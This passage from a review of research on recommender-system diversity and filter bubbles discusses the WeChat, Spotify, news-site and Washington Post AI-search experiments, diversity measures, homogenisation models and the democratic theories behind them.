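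Interleaving could take articles from anywhere in the ranking, while the text methods chose only from the ten most relevant. This may explain part of the difference in clicks, so the result doesn't show that topic labels are a bad basis for diversity in general. A fairer comparison would apply interleaving to the same ten articles.

Verachtert and colleagues also surveyed users of a page with 20 recommendations. People rated the BERT lists as more relevant than undiversified ones (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5) but not as more varied (3.48 against 3.67, a difference that could be chance). Only about 180 people answered each week, from around 11,000 pop-ups, and the site showed the two kinds of list in different weeks. Even so, the result suggests that people may not notice an improvement in a diversity score.

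### When accuracy and diversity really conflict

Castells, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Novelty and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, point out that novelty and diversity are easy to increase by giving up accuracy, but that improving the balance between them and accuracy is difficult.

Adding novelty and diversity to the ranking can lower the total predicted relevance but never raise it, because a list of the articles with the highest predicted relevance already has the highest possible total. In the worked example, no choice of weights could have produced a total above 2.45. A lower total is a real loss to the reader if the predictions are right, each article's value to her doesn't depend on the others, and the total is what matters. For example, a fan who wants every match report today and nothing else is worse off with a varied feed.

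Often, though, an article's value depends on the others in the list. Suppose a reader wants politics on seven visits out of ten and sport on the other three, and the app can't tell which kind of visit this is. A list of ten politics articles contains an average of seven she wants, but on three visits in ten it contains none. If the app replaces one politics article with a sport article, the average falls to 9 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 6.6, but she finds something on every visit. The first list therefore gets a higher accuracy score if the score counts wanted articles, while the second does better if it counts visits on which she finds something. Castells and colleagues make the same case for hedging when a system is unsure what someone wants, and Verachtert and colleagues suggest that hedging may explain the extra clicks on NU.nl.

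Steck showed how strongly a count of correct predictions can favour a person's main interest. If a system's only data is that someone watches 70% romance and 30% action, predicting romance every time is right 70% of the time, while predicting each genre in proportion is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Data on individual films doesn't necessarily remove this bias. In the MovieLens data, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This person is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance is more likely to be watched than the top action film, and the most accurate list of ten has no action films.

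Offline tests can add their own bias. They compare recommendations with logged clicks or ratings, so a recommender gets no credit for suggesting something the person would have liked but never saw. An offline test can therefore exaggerate how much relevance is lost by adding novelty, and we can't work out the size of the exaggeration from the test itself.

Some of the conflict between relevance and diversity can also come from the model rather than from people's tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of a video recommender's suggestions fell during training, and that higher entropy typically went with lower accuracy. They suspected that the model was summarising each person in a single list of numbers, which the person's main interests dominated. When they gave each of eight broad categories its own small add-on to the model, trained only on that category, recall in the top ten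 rose from 1.45% to 1.75%, and entropy was higher than in the original model.

A similar change to a second model, which also separated short-term from long-term interests, raised accuracy by 9.6% for all users and by 10.2% for the 283,497 who went on to watch a category absent from their history. A video could belong to several of the eight categories, so the shares could add up to more than 1 and the figures aren't comparable with ordinary topic entropy.

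Changing the model can also move novelty and diversity in opposite directions. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compared profiles written by a language model with a simple average of what each person had watched. The written profiles made lists about 4% more diverse but reduced novelty, measured as unpopularity, by 18–20%, a drop that a team tracking only diversity would have missed.

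### Asking before changing the feed

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested RED-REC, a system that lets people say whether they want something different, rather than inferring it as all the methods so far do. After someone has scrolled through about 20 posts, a button offers an analysis of the feed, which might show that 75% of it is food and fashion. The person can then click an option such as more travel, less food or a surprise, and answer one follow-up question. RED-REC replaces 20–30% of the posts at each refresh, so the feed changes gradually.

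Xie and Qi recruited 28 people and gave them feeds in which about 80% of posts came from two or three categories. Everyone tried an ordinary feed and a feed with a search bar. Half then used RED-REC, and the other half used a chat assistant that waited for them to type. The table shows how much the topic entropy of the posts participants viewed rose during 15 minutes of browsing.

| Interface | Average gain in entropy (bits) | Categories browsed |
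|---|---|---|
| Feed only | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| Feed with search | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| Chat started by the user | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| RED-REC | 1.24 | 7.4 |

A gain of 1.24 bits multiplies the effective number of topics by about 2.4. People felt about as much in control with RED-REC as with the chat assistant. They spent longer on the new posts (4.8 seconds) than on the original ones (2.3 seconds). Only half the chat group opened the assistant in the first five minutes, and some later said they hadn't known what to say.

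RED-REC was the only system that asked first or offered ready-made options, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The instructions also invited people to change a feed that felt repetitive, and the researchers had made the feeds repetitive on purpose, so people at home may ignore the button. Also, 15 minutes is too short to show whether new interests last. Still, asking avoids a weakness of the adaptive re-rankers, because someone with a narrow history can say they want something else.

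### What regulators ask for

China and the European Union both regulate recommender systems, but neither has set a numerical score for novelty or diversity. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies launched a campaign on algorithms that targeted "information cocoons", the usual Chinese term for filter bubbles. They told platforms to build safeguards against cocoons and make recommended content more diverse, but didn't define a topic, a measure or a minimum. The EU's Digital Services Act concentrates on transparency and choice. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism, and Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version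 of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A platform could meet Article 38 by listing posts by date, which might give a particular person a wider or narrower mix of topics than the personalised feed.

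## Whether personalised feeds narrow what people see and read

Whether a personalised feed counts as narrow depends on what it is compared with, since it can be narrower than one alternative and wider than another. One large experiment compared personalised recommendations with articles shared by friends on WeChat, and another compared them with a list of popular podcasts on Spotify. Researchers studying news sites have compared them with editors' choices, random selection and what the same readers saw earlier.

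### Algorithm against friends on WeChat

WeChat's "Top Stories" channel shows users articles recommended by friends and articles picked by an algorithm. Friends recommend an article by tapping a "wow" button, which puts it in the user's feed with their names underneath, newest recommendation first. The algorithm picks articles for each user to increase clicks, likes and return visits. For two weeks from 14 January 2022, Huang and colleagues randomly divided 2,141,267 users into three groups of about 714,000. One group got the algorithm's articles, another got friends' articles with the friends' names shown, and the third got friends' articles with the names hidden. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of seeing a friend's endorsement.

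Huang and colleagues calculated the new-topic score and marginal entropy of every article that appeared on a user's screen, and of every article the user clicked. The table compares two of the groups with the third, which saw friends' articles without names.

| Measure | Algorithm | Friends, names shown |
|---|---|---|
| New-topic score, articles shown | 1.3% lower | No significant difference |
| Marginal entropy, articles shown | 0.0016 lower | No significant difference |
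| New-topic score, articles clicked | 2.82% higher | 0.68% higher |
| Marginal entropy, articles clicked | 0.0051 higher | 0.0017 higher |

The algorithm showed people slightly fewer articles on new topics than friends did, but people in the algorithm group clicked on slightly more of them.

Huang and colleagues don't say whether their percentages are percentage points or relative changes, but they are almost certainly relative changes, assuming that the published averages pool all articles instead of averaging each user first. The regression results imply click rates for familiar and new topics in each group. With those rates, a gap of 1.3 points in what people saw would produce a gap of less than half a point in what they clicked, far below the reported 2.82. Relative changes fit much better. If 49% of the algorithm's articles were on new topics, the click rates give a relative gap of 2.8%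 between the algorithm group and the group with hidden names, and 0.6% between the two friend groups, close to the reported 0.68%.

On that reading, the results look like this:

| | Algorithm | Friends, names shown | Friends, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of articles shown that were on new topics | 49.0% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Click rate, familiar topics | 16.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Click rate, new topics | 10.4% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
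| Share of clicks that were on new topics | 37.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |

The share of articles on new topics was about 0.6 percentage points lower in the algorithm's feed than in the feed with hidden names, but the share of clicks on new topics was about 1.0 percentage point higher. Each user saw about 45 articles in the two weeks. People in the algorithm group clicked on about 2.3 articles on new topics each, compared with 2.1 in the group with hidden names, or roughly one extra click for every four or five people.

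The effect on entropy was just as small. For the reader in earlier sections with ten past clicks, a science article leaves the entropy of her history 0.38 bits higher than another politics article would. A rise of 0.0051 in the average is like changing one click in every 50 to 75 from politics to science, depending on whether the study measured entropy in nats or bits.

### The gap between novelty shown and novelty clicked

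The difference between the algorithm and friends is much smaller than the difference between what people saw and what they clicked. In every group, new topics made up about half the articles on screen but little more than a third of the clicks. Overall, the odds of a click on a new topic were 0.518 times those on a familiar one. Using regressions, Huang and colleagues estimated this ratio at 0.55 for the algorithm group and 0.50 for the group with hidden names, so the algorithm reduced people's reluctance to click on new topics but did not remove it.

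A likely explanation is that the algorithm was more selective about new topics. A friend who loves astronomy may recommend every eclipse story to a football fan, while the algorithm can recommend only the astronomy articles that other football fans have clicked. It may show her fewer astronomy articles than the friend does and still get more clicks on them. In relative terms, the click rate for the algorithm's articles was 6% higher than in the group with hidden names on familiar topics and 14% higher on new topics.

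Among articles that friends had shared, showing the friends' names also raised the click rate, from 5.2% to 5.7% on new topics and from 12.0% to 12.7% on familiar ones. People may trust a friend's judgement more when they know little about a subject, although the experiment can't separate trust from curiosity about the friend or a wish to conform.

Even the friend groups mostly saw articles chosen by the algorithm, because WeChat filled the feed with algorithmic recommendations when friends' articles ran out. Of the 65.4 million articles that appeared on screen in the two friend groups, only about 7.5 million, or 11.5%, seem to have come from friends. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the measured differences between the algorithm and friends as lower bounds. If the rest of the friend groups' feeds resembled the algorithm group's, an overall gap of 0.6 points would mean that friends' articles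 were on new topics 5 or 6 points more often than the algorithm's. To check whether the mixing had affected their findings, they repeated the analysis on users whom a model predicted would receive friends' articles. The model was right about 82% of the time, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

### WeChat as a test of the filter bubble

Huang and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the belief that algorithms create filter bubbles. Their experiment does show that an algorithm designed for engagement can lead people to click on more new topics than their friends' recommendations do.

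The experiment has a serious gap as a test of Pariser's claim, because no group saw an unpersonalised feed, such as one ordered by date or by popularity among all users. A feed of friends' articles is also partly tailored to the user, since people tend to befriend others with similar interests. The experiment is therefore compatible with the algorithm's feed being slightly less novel than the friends' feed and far less novel than an unpersonalised one, but also with it being more novel than an unpersonalised one.

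The exposure result also leans towards Pariser's view, if anything, because the algorithm showed people articles that were less novel. The case against filter bubbles depends on the clicks. Clicks matter if the concern is what people learn, because people learn little from a headline alone. But people can only click on what they see, so a feed that gradually stopped showing unfamiliar topics would eventually reduce clicks on them too.

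The experiment could not detect such a gradual change. Each user's history stayed fixed at the month before the experiment, two weeks is a short time for a feed to adapt, and the published comparison averages over the whole period. Users had only 12.5 past clicks on average, so many of the "new" topics were probably ones they had read about before that month. Marginal entropy also can't detect repetition within the feed, as an earlier section showed.

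The randomisation looks sound. The groups had similar ages, networks and past behaviour, and an extra group given the same treatment as one of the others behaved like it. With more than two million users, even the small differences found are unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the three authors, Huang and Lin, list an affiliation with Tencent, which owns WeChat. WeChat wanted to compare algorithmic selection with its older system of sharing between friends. None of this suggests that the figures are wrong, but a non-disclosure agreement restricts access to the data, so outsiders can't easily check them or try a different baseline.

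### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify that compared personalised podcast suggestions with less personalised ones. It ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the app. Each user saw a shelf of ten suggestions, labelled "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

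Personalisation increased the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%, from a low 0.077. The increase came from new listeners. The number of people who streamed at least one podcast rose by 36.3%, while those who would have listened with either list streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of each listener's streams across 13 podcast categories. Among people who streamed any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, at about 0.55 nats instead of 0.62. This is equivalent to streams spread evenly over about 1.7 categories instead of 1.9. But among everyone in the experiment, including those who streamed none, average entropy was 21.2% higher with personalisation.

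Both figures are correct. Someone who hears no podcasts has an entropy of zero, so turning non-listeners into listeners can raise the average for all users even if each listener hears a narrower mix. With 36.3% more listeners and 11.5% less entropy per listener, the average for all users is multiplied by 1.363 × 0.885 = 1.21, a rise of about 21%. Whether personalisation made listening more or less diverse therefore depends on whether the average includes non-listeners.

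Comparing only those who listened is also a problem, because personalisation drew in people who would otherwise have heard nothing, and they may have had narrower interests. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimate the effect on people who would have listened with either list. For them, entropy fell by 11.3% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 12.3%), so the change in who listened doesn't seem to explain the drop. The estimate uses age, gender and account age to infer who these people were. It would be biased if something else, such as a passion for one subject, affected both whether people started listening and how widely they listened.

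The entropy scores also depend on very few podcasts. People who listened only because of the personalised list streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average, so the number of category tags on each podcast strongly affects the scores. Spotify's data had between one and ten tags per podcast, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. A person who plays one podcast has an entropy of 0 if it has a single tag and ln 4 = 1.39 nats if it has four. Some of the fall could therefore have come from the neural network recommending podcasts with fewer tags, though Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much.

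Each listener's mix became narrower, but the mixes differed more from one listener to another. Holtz and colleagues measured the distance between each listener's category shares and the group's average shares as one minus their cosine similarity, then averaged the squared distances. This measure of aggregate diversity rose by 6.0%, from 0.710 to 0.753. A list of popular podcasts pushes everyone in a demographic group towards the same few shows, whereas personalised lists might give a jazz fan ten music podcasts and a fan of workout playlists ten fitness podcasts.

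The effects were larger for podcasts that people started from the home screen, where the shelf was:

| Effect of personalisation | From the home screen | From elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy per listener | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +14.0% | No significant change |

The small drop in entropy elsewhere suggests that recommendations may also affect what people look for on their own, for example if someone samples a show on the home screen and later searches for a similar one. But each column compares entropy only among people who listened through that part of the app, so the drop could also reflect a change in who listened.

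Most of the effects faded quickly when the experiment ended, which suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions didn't change people's tastes much. This is weaker evidence about the effect of years of personalised suggestions, because Spotify briefly removed the shelf after the test and then gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position, so the two groups were soon seeing the same kind of suggestions again.

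### Why both experiments can be right

The WeChat result seems to show personalisation broadening what people click, and the Spotify result seems to show it narrowing what they play. They differ in three ways that matter:

| | WeChat | Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the algorithm | Articles friends shared, plus algorithmic filler | Podcasts popular with similar people |
| Users' history on the service | 12.5 article clicks in the past month, on average | No podcasts |
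| What entropy measured | How much each click would add to past clicks | The mix of podcasts each listener streamed |

The third difference alone could reverse the result, because a run of clicks on one new topic, like the all-science list in an earlier section, scores high by WeChat's measure and zero by Spotify's.

The new-topic score could not have separated the two groups on Spotify in the same way. Nobody in either group had played a podcast before, so anyone's first podcast would have been new, whichever list it came from. A fairer comparison of the two services would calculate both scores for each, along with the entropy of the suggestions, which Holtz and colleagues don't report. Their study measures what people played, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the suggestions and how much came from people's choices among the ten podcasts.

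An algorithm may narrow people's choices more when it replaces a general list than when it replaces recommendations from people they know, although neither experiment tested this directly. The most popular podcasts among Danish women in their twenties, for example, might include comedy, news and true crime because many different people like each of them. Replacing that list with a personalised one removes a source of variety. On WeChat, the algorithm replaced recommendations from friends, whose interests were already close to the user's.

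### Editors, algorithms and chance

In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) compared recommendations by editors and algorithms at the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, whose site showed three recommendations beside each article. For 1,000 articles published in one week of September 2016, they collected the editors' choices and simulated what six other methods would have picked from 21,973 articles. Two of these methods used the full reading histories of 500 users.

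The study used a 50-topic model to measure topic distance, which is how far each recommended article's topics were from those of the article on the page. It also calculated entropy from the newspaper's own sections.

| Method | Topic distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 91.3 | 0.81 |
| Most popular | 95.6 | 0.83 |
| Read by others who read this article | 90.0 | 0.88 |
| Similar text to this article | 94.4 | 0.85 |
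| Read by people with a similar history | 116.0 | 0.95 |
| Similar text to articles in the user's history | 96.2 | 0.85 |
| Random | 114.6 | 0.83 |

Most of the methods scored about the same as the editors, and the most diverse method was personalised. Recommendations based on people with similar histories had higher entropy than random ones. This can happen because random picks reflect the mix of articles the newspaper publishes. If half the articles are in one section, about half of the random picks will be too, while a recommender may spread its picks more evenly.

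However, the editors' picks were an easy standard to meet, because the box suggested further reading beside a particular article and the editors often chose something from the same section. Their front page might have been much more varied.

Topic distance also favours methods that use a person's history. Suppose someone reads only football and economics. A recommender that uses her history may suggest three economics articles beside a football article. Their topic is far from football, so the method scores well, although she sees nothing outside her two usual subjects. A new-topic score based on her history would be zero. The high score for personalised recommendations therefore doesn't show that they introduced people to anything unfamiliar. The entropy result is better evidence of variety, but it covers only lists of three.

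Möller and colleagues note that no one in their simulation clicked on a recommendation, so the system could not learn from how readers responded. They warn that with such feedback, rarely read subjects could gradually disappear unless designers protected them. They studied topics and tone within a single quality newspaper, and say they did not measure viewpoints.

### Following the same readers over time

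Researchers have to follow real users to find out whether feedback narrows a feed. *How should we measure filter bubbles* (2023) did this with data from two western European news websites. Both used collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar readers have read. The study measured the variety of articles recommended to each user from sign-up onwards. Topic variety fell slightly in the first weeks, but the study found no evidence that political variety fell.

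Variety can also change for other reasons, such as an election campaign, so the study used a regression model to separate the effect of time since signing up from other influences. This gave results that were more reliable and easier to interpret than those from earlier methods.

One would expect a small early fall in diversity as a recommender learns. It has almost no data on a new user, so its first suggestions are likely to be general. As clicks accumulate, it can drop subjects the person ignores. The fall meets the technological definition of a filter bubble only if choices by the people and companies involved caused it. This is hard to establish without a group that received unpersonalised recommendations over the same weeks, because regression can adjust only for influences the researchers have measured.

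The two results also show why inferring viewpoints from topics is risky. But a small loss of political variety could have gone undetected, and two news websites with their own editorial standards may differ considerably from an open platform where anyone can post.

### What a count of studies can show

Results on this question are mixed. For their systematic review, *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) searched for research published since 2012, found 312 papers and kept 34. They concluded that filter bubbles do exist in recommender systems.

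The review's own classification gives much weaker support. Four studies found a filter bubble by experiment and two did not. Another 27 only assumed one, usually to introduce a method for reducing it, so they aren't evidence that filter bubbles are common. The selection rules also favoured such papers, since proposing a solution to filter bubbles was one of the grounds for including a study. The totals are unreliable as well, because the review's table lists four experimental studies in favour, while its text mentions three out of 25 experiments.

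Even the six experimental studies don't all measure the same thing. One of the two that found no bubble used data from an online music service, where people who followed recommendations bought music that was more like other people's purchases, but each person could still have been buying a narrower range of music than before. The other found that people were more satisfied with recommendations they considered serendipitous, which doesn't show how a recommender changes what they read over time. The four studies that did find a bubble used data from online shops, a web television service and film ratings. The four-to-two count therefore doesn't show whether, say, a news feed narrows the topics its readers see.

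### Getting people to read a wider mix

The WeChat experiment suggests that when a feed shows people more variety, only part of the increase carries over to what they click. *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) tested how much carries over when a newsletter balances something other than topics. For five weeks in May and June 2025, 120 American readers received a daily email with ten main articles from the Associated Press (AP) news agency. All the readers got a mix of topics calibrated to their past clicks. For two-thirds of them, the system also matched the balance of domestic and world news to the balance in AP's output that day.

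The balancing worked almost completely on the screen. Sun and colleagues measured the mismatch between the newsletters and AP's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Steck used for calibration. The extra balancing reduced it by 97%, from about 0.06. The mismatch between AP's output and what people clicked fell by 93%, from about 0.10. If AP published equal amounts of domestic and world news, those figures would correspond to these shares:

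| Share of domestic news | Topics only | Topics and location |
|---|---|---|
| In the newsletter | 67% | 53% |
| Among clicks | 71% | 56% |

Readers' clicks therefore followed the newsletter closely, and the study found no significant change in how often people clicked. Exposure led to reading much more than it did for new topics on WeChat. The most likely reason is that people care less about where a story happens than about its subject. In the same experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in a reader's past interest in an article's topics raised the odds of a click by 22%, compared with 8% for past interest in its location. If people had no preference about location, their clicks would have the same balance of locations as the newsletter.

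The extra balancing also made readers rely more on their topic preferences. The effect of past topic interest was 28% stronger in the group with the basic version, so a sports fan whose newsletter carried more world news may simply have clicked on foreign sport. That would broaden the fan's reading geographically without adding a topic.

A third of the readers got the balanced newsletter, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, rewrote the headlines and summaries of some articles to connect them with each reader's interests. For example, if someone had read about a European antitrust case against Google, the model could mention that case in the headline of a story about Google's trial in the United States. Overall, the rewriting did not significantly increase the diversity of what people clicked beyond the effect of the balancing.

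Rewriting looked more promising when the model linked an article to a specific event the person had read about. The odds of a click were then about 42% higher than for articles the model had left alone, although the evidence for this was weak. Mentioning only a general topic the person liked had no clear benefit. The system could make specific links for only 10% of articles because the researchers required a close match. They added this requirement after an early version linked a report of a woman's death to one about new leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination".

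Only 67 of the 120 participants clicked on anything, so effects on total clicks would have been hard to detect. The mismatch with AP's output also shrank over the weeks in the group without the extra balancing. Sun and colleagues attribute this to readers following the news cycle, but small-sample bias may have contributed. They calculated each score from all the articles so far, and a longer record tends to match the supply more closely by chance alone. The large difference between the groups is harder to explain by this bias, because all of them received newsletters over the same period.

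## One reader's breadth and what readers have in common

Topic entropy describes one person's mix of topics, so it can rise for every reader even if readers have no more in common than before. Suppose Ana and Ben use a news app with four topics, and each divides their reading evenly among the topics they follow.

| | Ana reads | Ben reads | Effective topics per reader | Overlap | Effective topics for the pair |
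|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and alike | Politics | Politics | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Narrow and different | Politics | Sport | 1 | 0% | 2 |
| Broad and alike | All four | All four | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Broad and partly different | Politics, sport, food | Sport, food, science | 3 | 67% | 3.8 |

The overlap is the smaller of the two readers' shares for each topic, added up over all topics. In the last row, both readers give a third of their reading to sport and a third to food, so the overlap is two-thirds. The last column pools everything the two read, so it measures aggregate diversity.

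Suppose the app broadens both readers' mixes to those in the last row. If both had read only politics, their overlap falls from 100% to 67%. If Ana had read only politics and Ben only sport, their overlap rises from 0% to 67%. The individual scores are the same in both cases, with each person's entropy rising from 0 to 1.58 bits.

When everyone reads the same amount, the exact relationship is:

audience entropy = average entropy of the readers + average difference between readers

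The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an earlier section used to compare two phases of a video feed. In the last row, audience entropy is 1.585 + 0.333 = 1.918 bits. Audience entropy can therefore rise because individuals read more widely or because their reading becomes less alike. On Spotify, personalisation narrowed each listener's mix but increased the differences between listeners.

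*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds a third level, the item. In an online shop, the three questions are whether each customer buys a wider range of products, whether a wider range of customers buys each product, and whether sales as a whole become more varied.

Broad reading guarantees overlap between readers only when there are few topics. Two people who each follow three of four topics must share at least two. With WeChat's 60 tags, they could each follow 30 and share none.

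### Articles, stories and topics in common

Researchers can also compare the lists that two people receive. Lü and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems*, define the distance between two lists as 1 minus the share of items they have in common. Two lists of ten items with four in common are 0.6 apart.

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, propose a measure called fragmentation, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

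fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × Σ sᵈ⁻¹ × A(d)

A(d) is the share of the top d stories that the two lists have in common, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly lower places lose weight. If two long lists are identical except that the top two stories are swapped, A(1) is 0 and every later value is 1. With s at 0.5, fragmentation is 0.5, although the lists contain the same stories. A system's fragmentation score is the average over all pairs of users.

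The measure compares stories, which are sets of articles about the same event, so two people who read different reports of one flood have that story in common. Counting identical articles would miss this overlap, and counting broad topics would group a flood in Spain with a storm in Florida. Grouping articles into stories is hard to automate. Polimeno, Reuver and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations*, tested several methods on 1,394 articles about ten events. Comparing articles by meaning worked much better than an earlier method that compared their words, but low fragmentation remained difficult to detect.

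### Filter bubbles and homogenisation

Homogenisation means that people with different tastes end up consuming similar things. Two earlier studies found that personalised recommendations weaken filter bubbles but increase homogenisation. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, argue that this trade-off is not inevitable, because each effect depends on two quantities that can change independently.

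They place every item's genre at a point on a line. Inter-user diversity is the variance of users' average genres, or how far apart people are. Intra-user diversity is the average variance within each user's own consumption, or how broad people are. From these they define:

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

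Suppose Ana and Ben each consume two items:

| | Ana's genres | Ben's genres | Inter-user | Intra-user | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | −5, −3 | 3, 5 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Both move to the middle | −2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Both broaden | −8, 0 | 0, 8 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.04 |

Either change reduces the filter bubble effect from 16 to 1. Moving to the middle makes the two people much more alike, while broadening makes them slightly less alike.

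Anwar and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users, each with a favourite genre. Most favourites, and most items, lie near the middle of the line. In each of 100 rounds, five new items arrive and every user consumes one item they haven't had before. Its value to them is

value = quality − distance between the item's genre and the user's favourite

Users have only rough estimates of each item's quality and genre, so they also use what the recommender tells them about it. The table compares the results with a baseline without recommendations.

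| What the recommender tells users | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item's true genre | Higher | Lower | Stronger |
| The item's true quality | Lower | Higher | Weaker |
| How many people, or similar people, consumed it | Much lower | Little change | Weaker |
| How popular it is within its genre | Lower | Higher | Weaker |
| Whether it is a good item far from the middle | Higher | Higher | Stronger |

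The third row covers three recommenders based on past consumption, as most real ones are. Most users have middling tastes, so middling items get the most views. The recommenders then promote those items to everyone, including people with unusual tastes. Homogeneity rises and the filter bubble effect weakens, but individuals don't consume a noticeably wider range.

Anwar and colleagues designed the last two recommenders to avoid this. One ranks items by popularity within their genre, which pushes everyone towards the best-known items in each genre. Users got about as much value from it as from the ordinary recommenders. The other promotes good niche items, which broadened what people with middling tastes consumed and left people with niche tastes close to their favourites. It reduced homogeneity, but users got only about as much value from it as they did with no recommendations.

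The ratio differs from Pariser's idea of a filter bubble because it can fall when nobody sees anything new. The simulated users choose from every item they haven't yet consumed, so the model leaves out Pariser's main fear, that a system would stop showing people certain subjects. Variance also differs from topic entropy because, like intra-list distance, it is higher when items are split between two extremes than when they are spread evenly.

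### AI answers at The Washington Post

A field experiment at The Washington Post measured both each reader's breadth and what readers had in common. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, the newspaper tested a search page that showed a language model's short answer to the reader's query above the usual results. The answer cited up to five articles from the archive. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 got the AI answers and 26,639 got only the usual results.

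BERTopic divided the archive into 58 topics. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of consumption, divided among the article's topics. Each AI answer that appeared on the screen also counted as one unit, divided according to the average topic mix of the articles it cited. "Shared" topics were the 14 that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

| Measure | Usual search | With AI answers |
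|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Units on shared topics, per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units on other topics, per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |

Individuals and the audience as a whole both spread their attention more widely, yet consumption of shared topics rose by 69%. Both were possible because total consumption rose by 82%. People searched 29% more often, and each search now delivered an answer as well as any articles they opened. Consumption of the other 44 topics rose by 95%, so shared topics fell from 50% to 46% of the total.

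Almost all of the increase in shared consumption (98%) came from the AI answers. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, the effective number of topics per reader was 4.58 without AI answers and 4.61 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of readers who opened an article on a shared topic fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%. The effective number of topics across the whole audience still rose, to 45.3.

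Whether AI search broadened individual reading therefore depends on whether people read the answers. Lee and colleagues argue that ignoring the answers would miss information readers received without clicking. Readers with AI answers spent 22% more time per search, which suggests that many read at least part of them. But the records show only that an answer appeared. Answers are also much shorter than articles, and consumption measured in words rose by 14% instead of 82%.

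Averaging topics also favours AI answers. An answer that cites five articles on five different topics has an effective number of five topics by itself, even if its text concentrates on one of them. When Lee and colleagues compared two randomly chosen articles or answers per reader, the gap was still 0.96 topics, so it doesn't come from volume alone. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it shrank to 0.32 when they refitted the topic model with a different random seed and grew to 4.22 when they estimated topics from the text of the answers.

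The individual scores also cover only people who read at least two articles or answers. That was 30% of readers with the usual search and 61% of those with AI answers, so the two scored groups may not be comparable, as with the podcast listeners on Spotify. Adjusting for readers' earlier behaviour made little difference here.

Lee and colleagues also compared readers in pairs. The average cosine similarity between two readers' topic mixes was 0.026 with the usual search and 0.068 with AI answers. These averages count a pair as 0 if either person consumed nothing, and about 60% of readers with the usual search consumed something on a measured topic, compared with 89% of those with AI answers. Without those pairs, the average rises less, from about 0.070 to 0.086. The direction of this smaller change is uncertain, because similarity among the remaining pairs fell when Lee and colleagues gave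 each article a single topic instead of a mix.

The newspaper ran the experiment and did not disclose its assignment code. The proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, so Lee and colleagues compared people who first searched on the same day. Readers choose the subject when they search, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether personalised feeds create filter bubbles.

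### What public debate needs people to share

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, says the media in a democracy should inform citizens and provide a forum where they meet one another's ideas. Personalisation can help inform citizens but harm the forum. Theories of democracy differ on how much the forum matters, and therefore on how much the news people read should overlap.

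In liberal theories, people decide for themselves what is worth knowing, and a citizen who prefers cat videos to politics does nothing wrong. It is therefore acceptable for readers to see few of the same items and for one reader's mix of topics to be narrow. Helberger suggests that some filter bubbles could serve as "expertise bubbles", in which specialists deepen the knowledge that others rely on. Citizens still need to hear about crises and to know enough to vote.

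Under participatory theories, citizens should take an active part in politics, so they need to know about the same issues. Vrijenhoek and colleagues translate this into low fragmentation, where people with different needs get different articles on the same topics. Under deliberative theories, people should also share a common agenda, but they should encounter opposing arguments about it. Two readers could have identical topic mixes and still not encounter those arguments.

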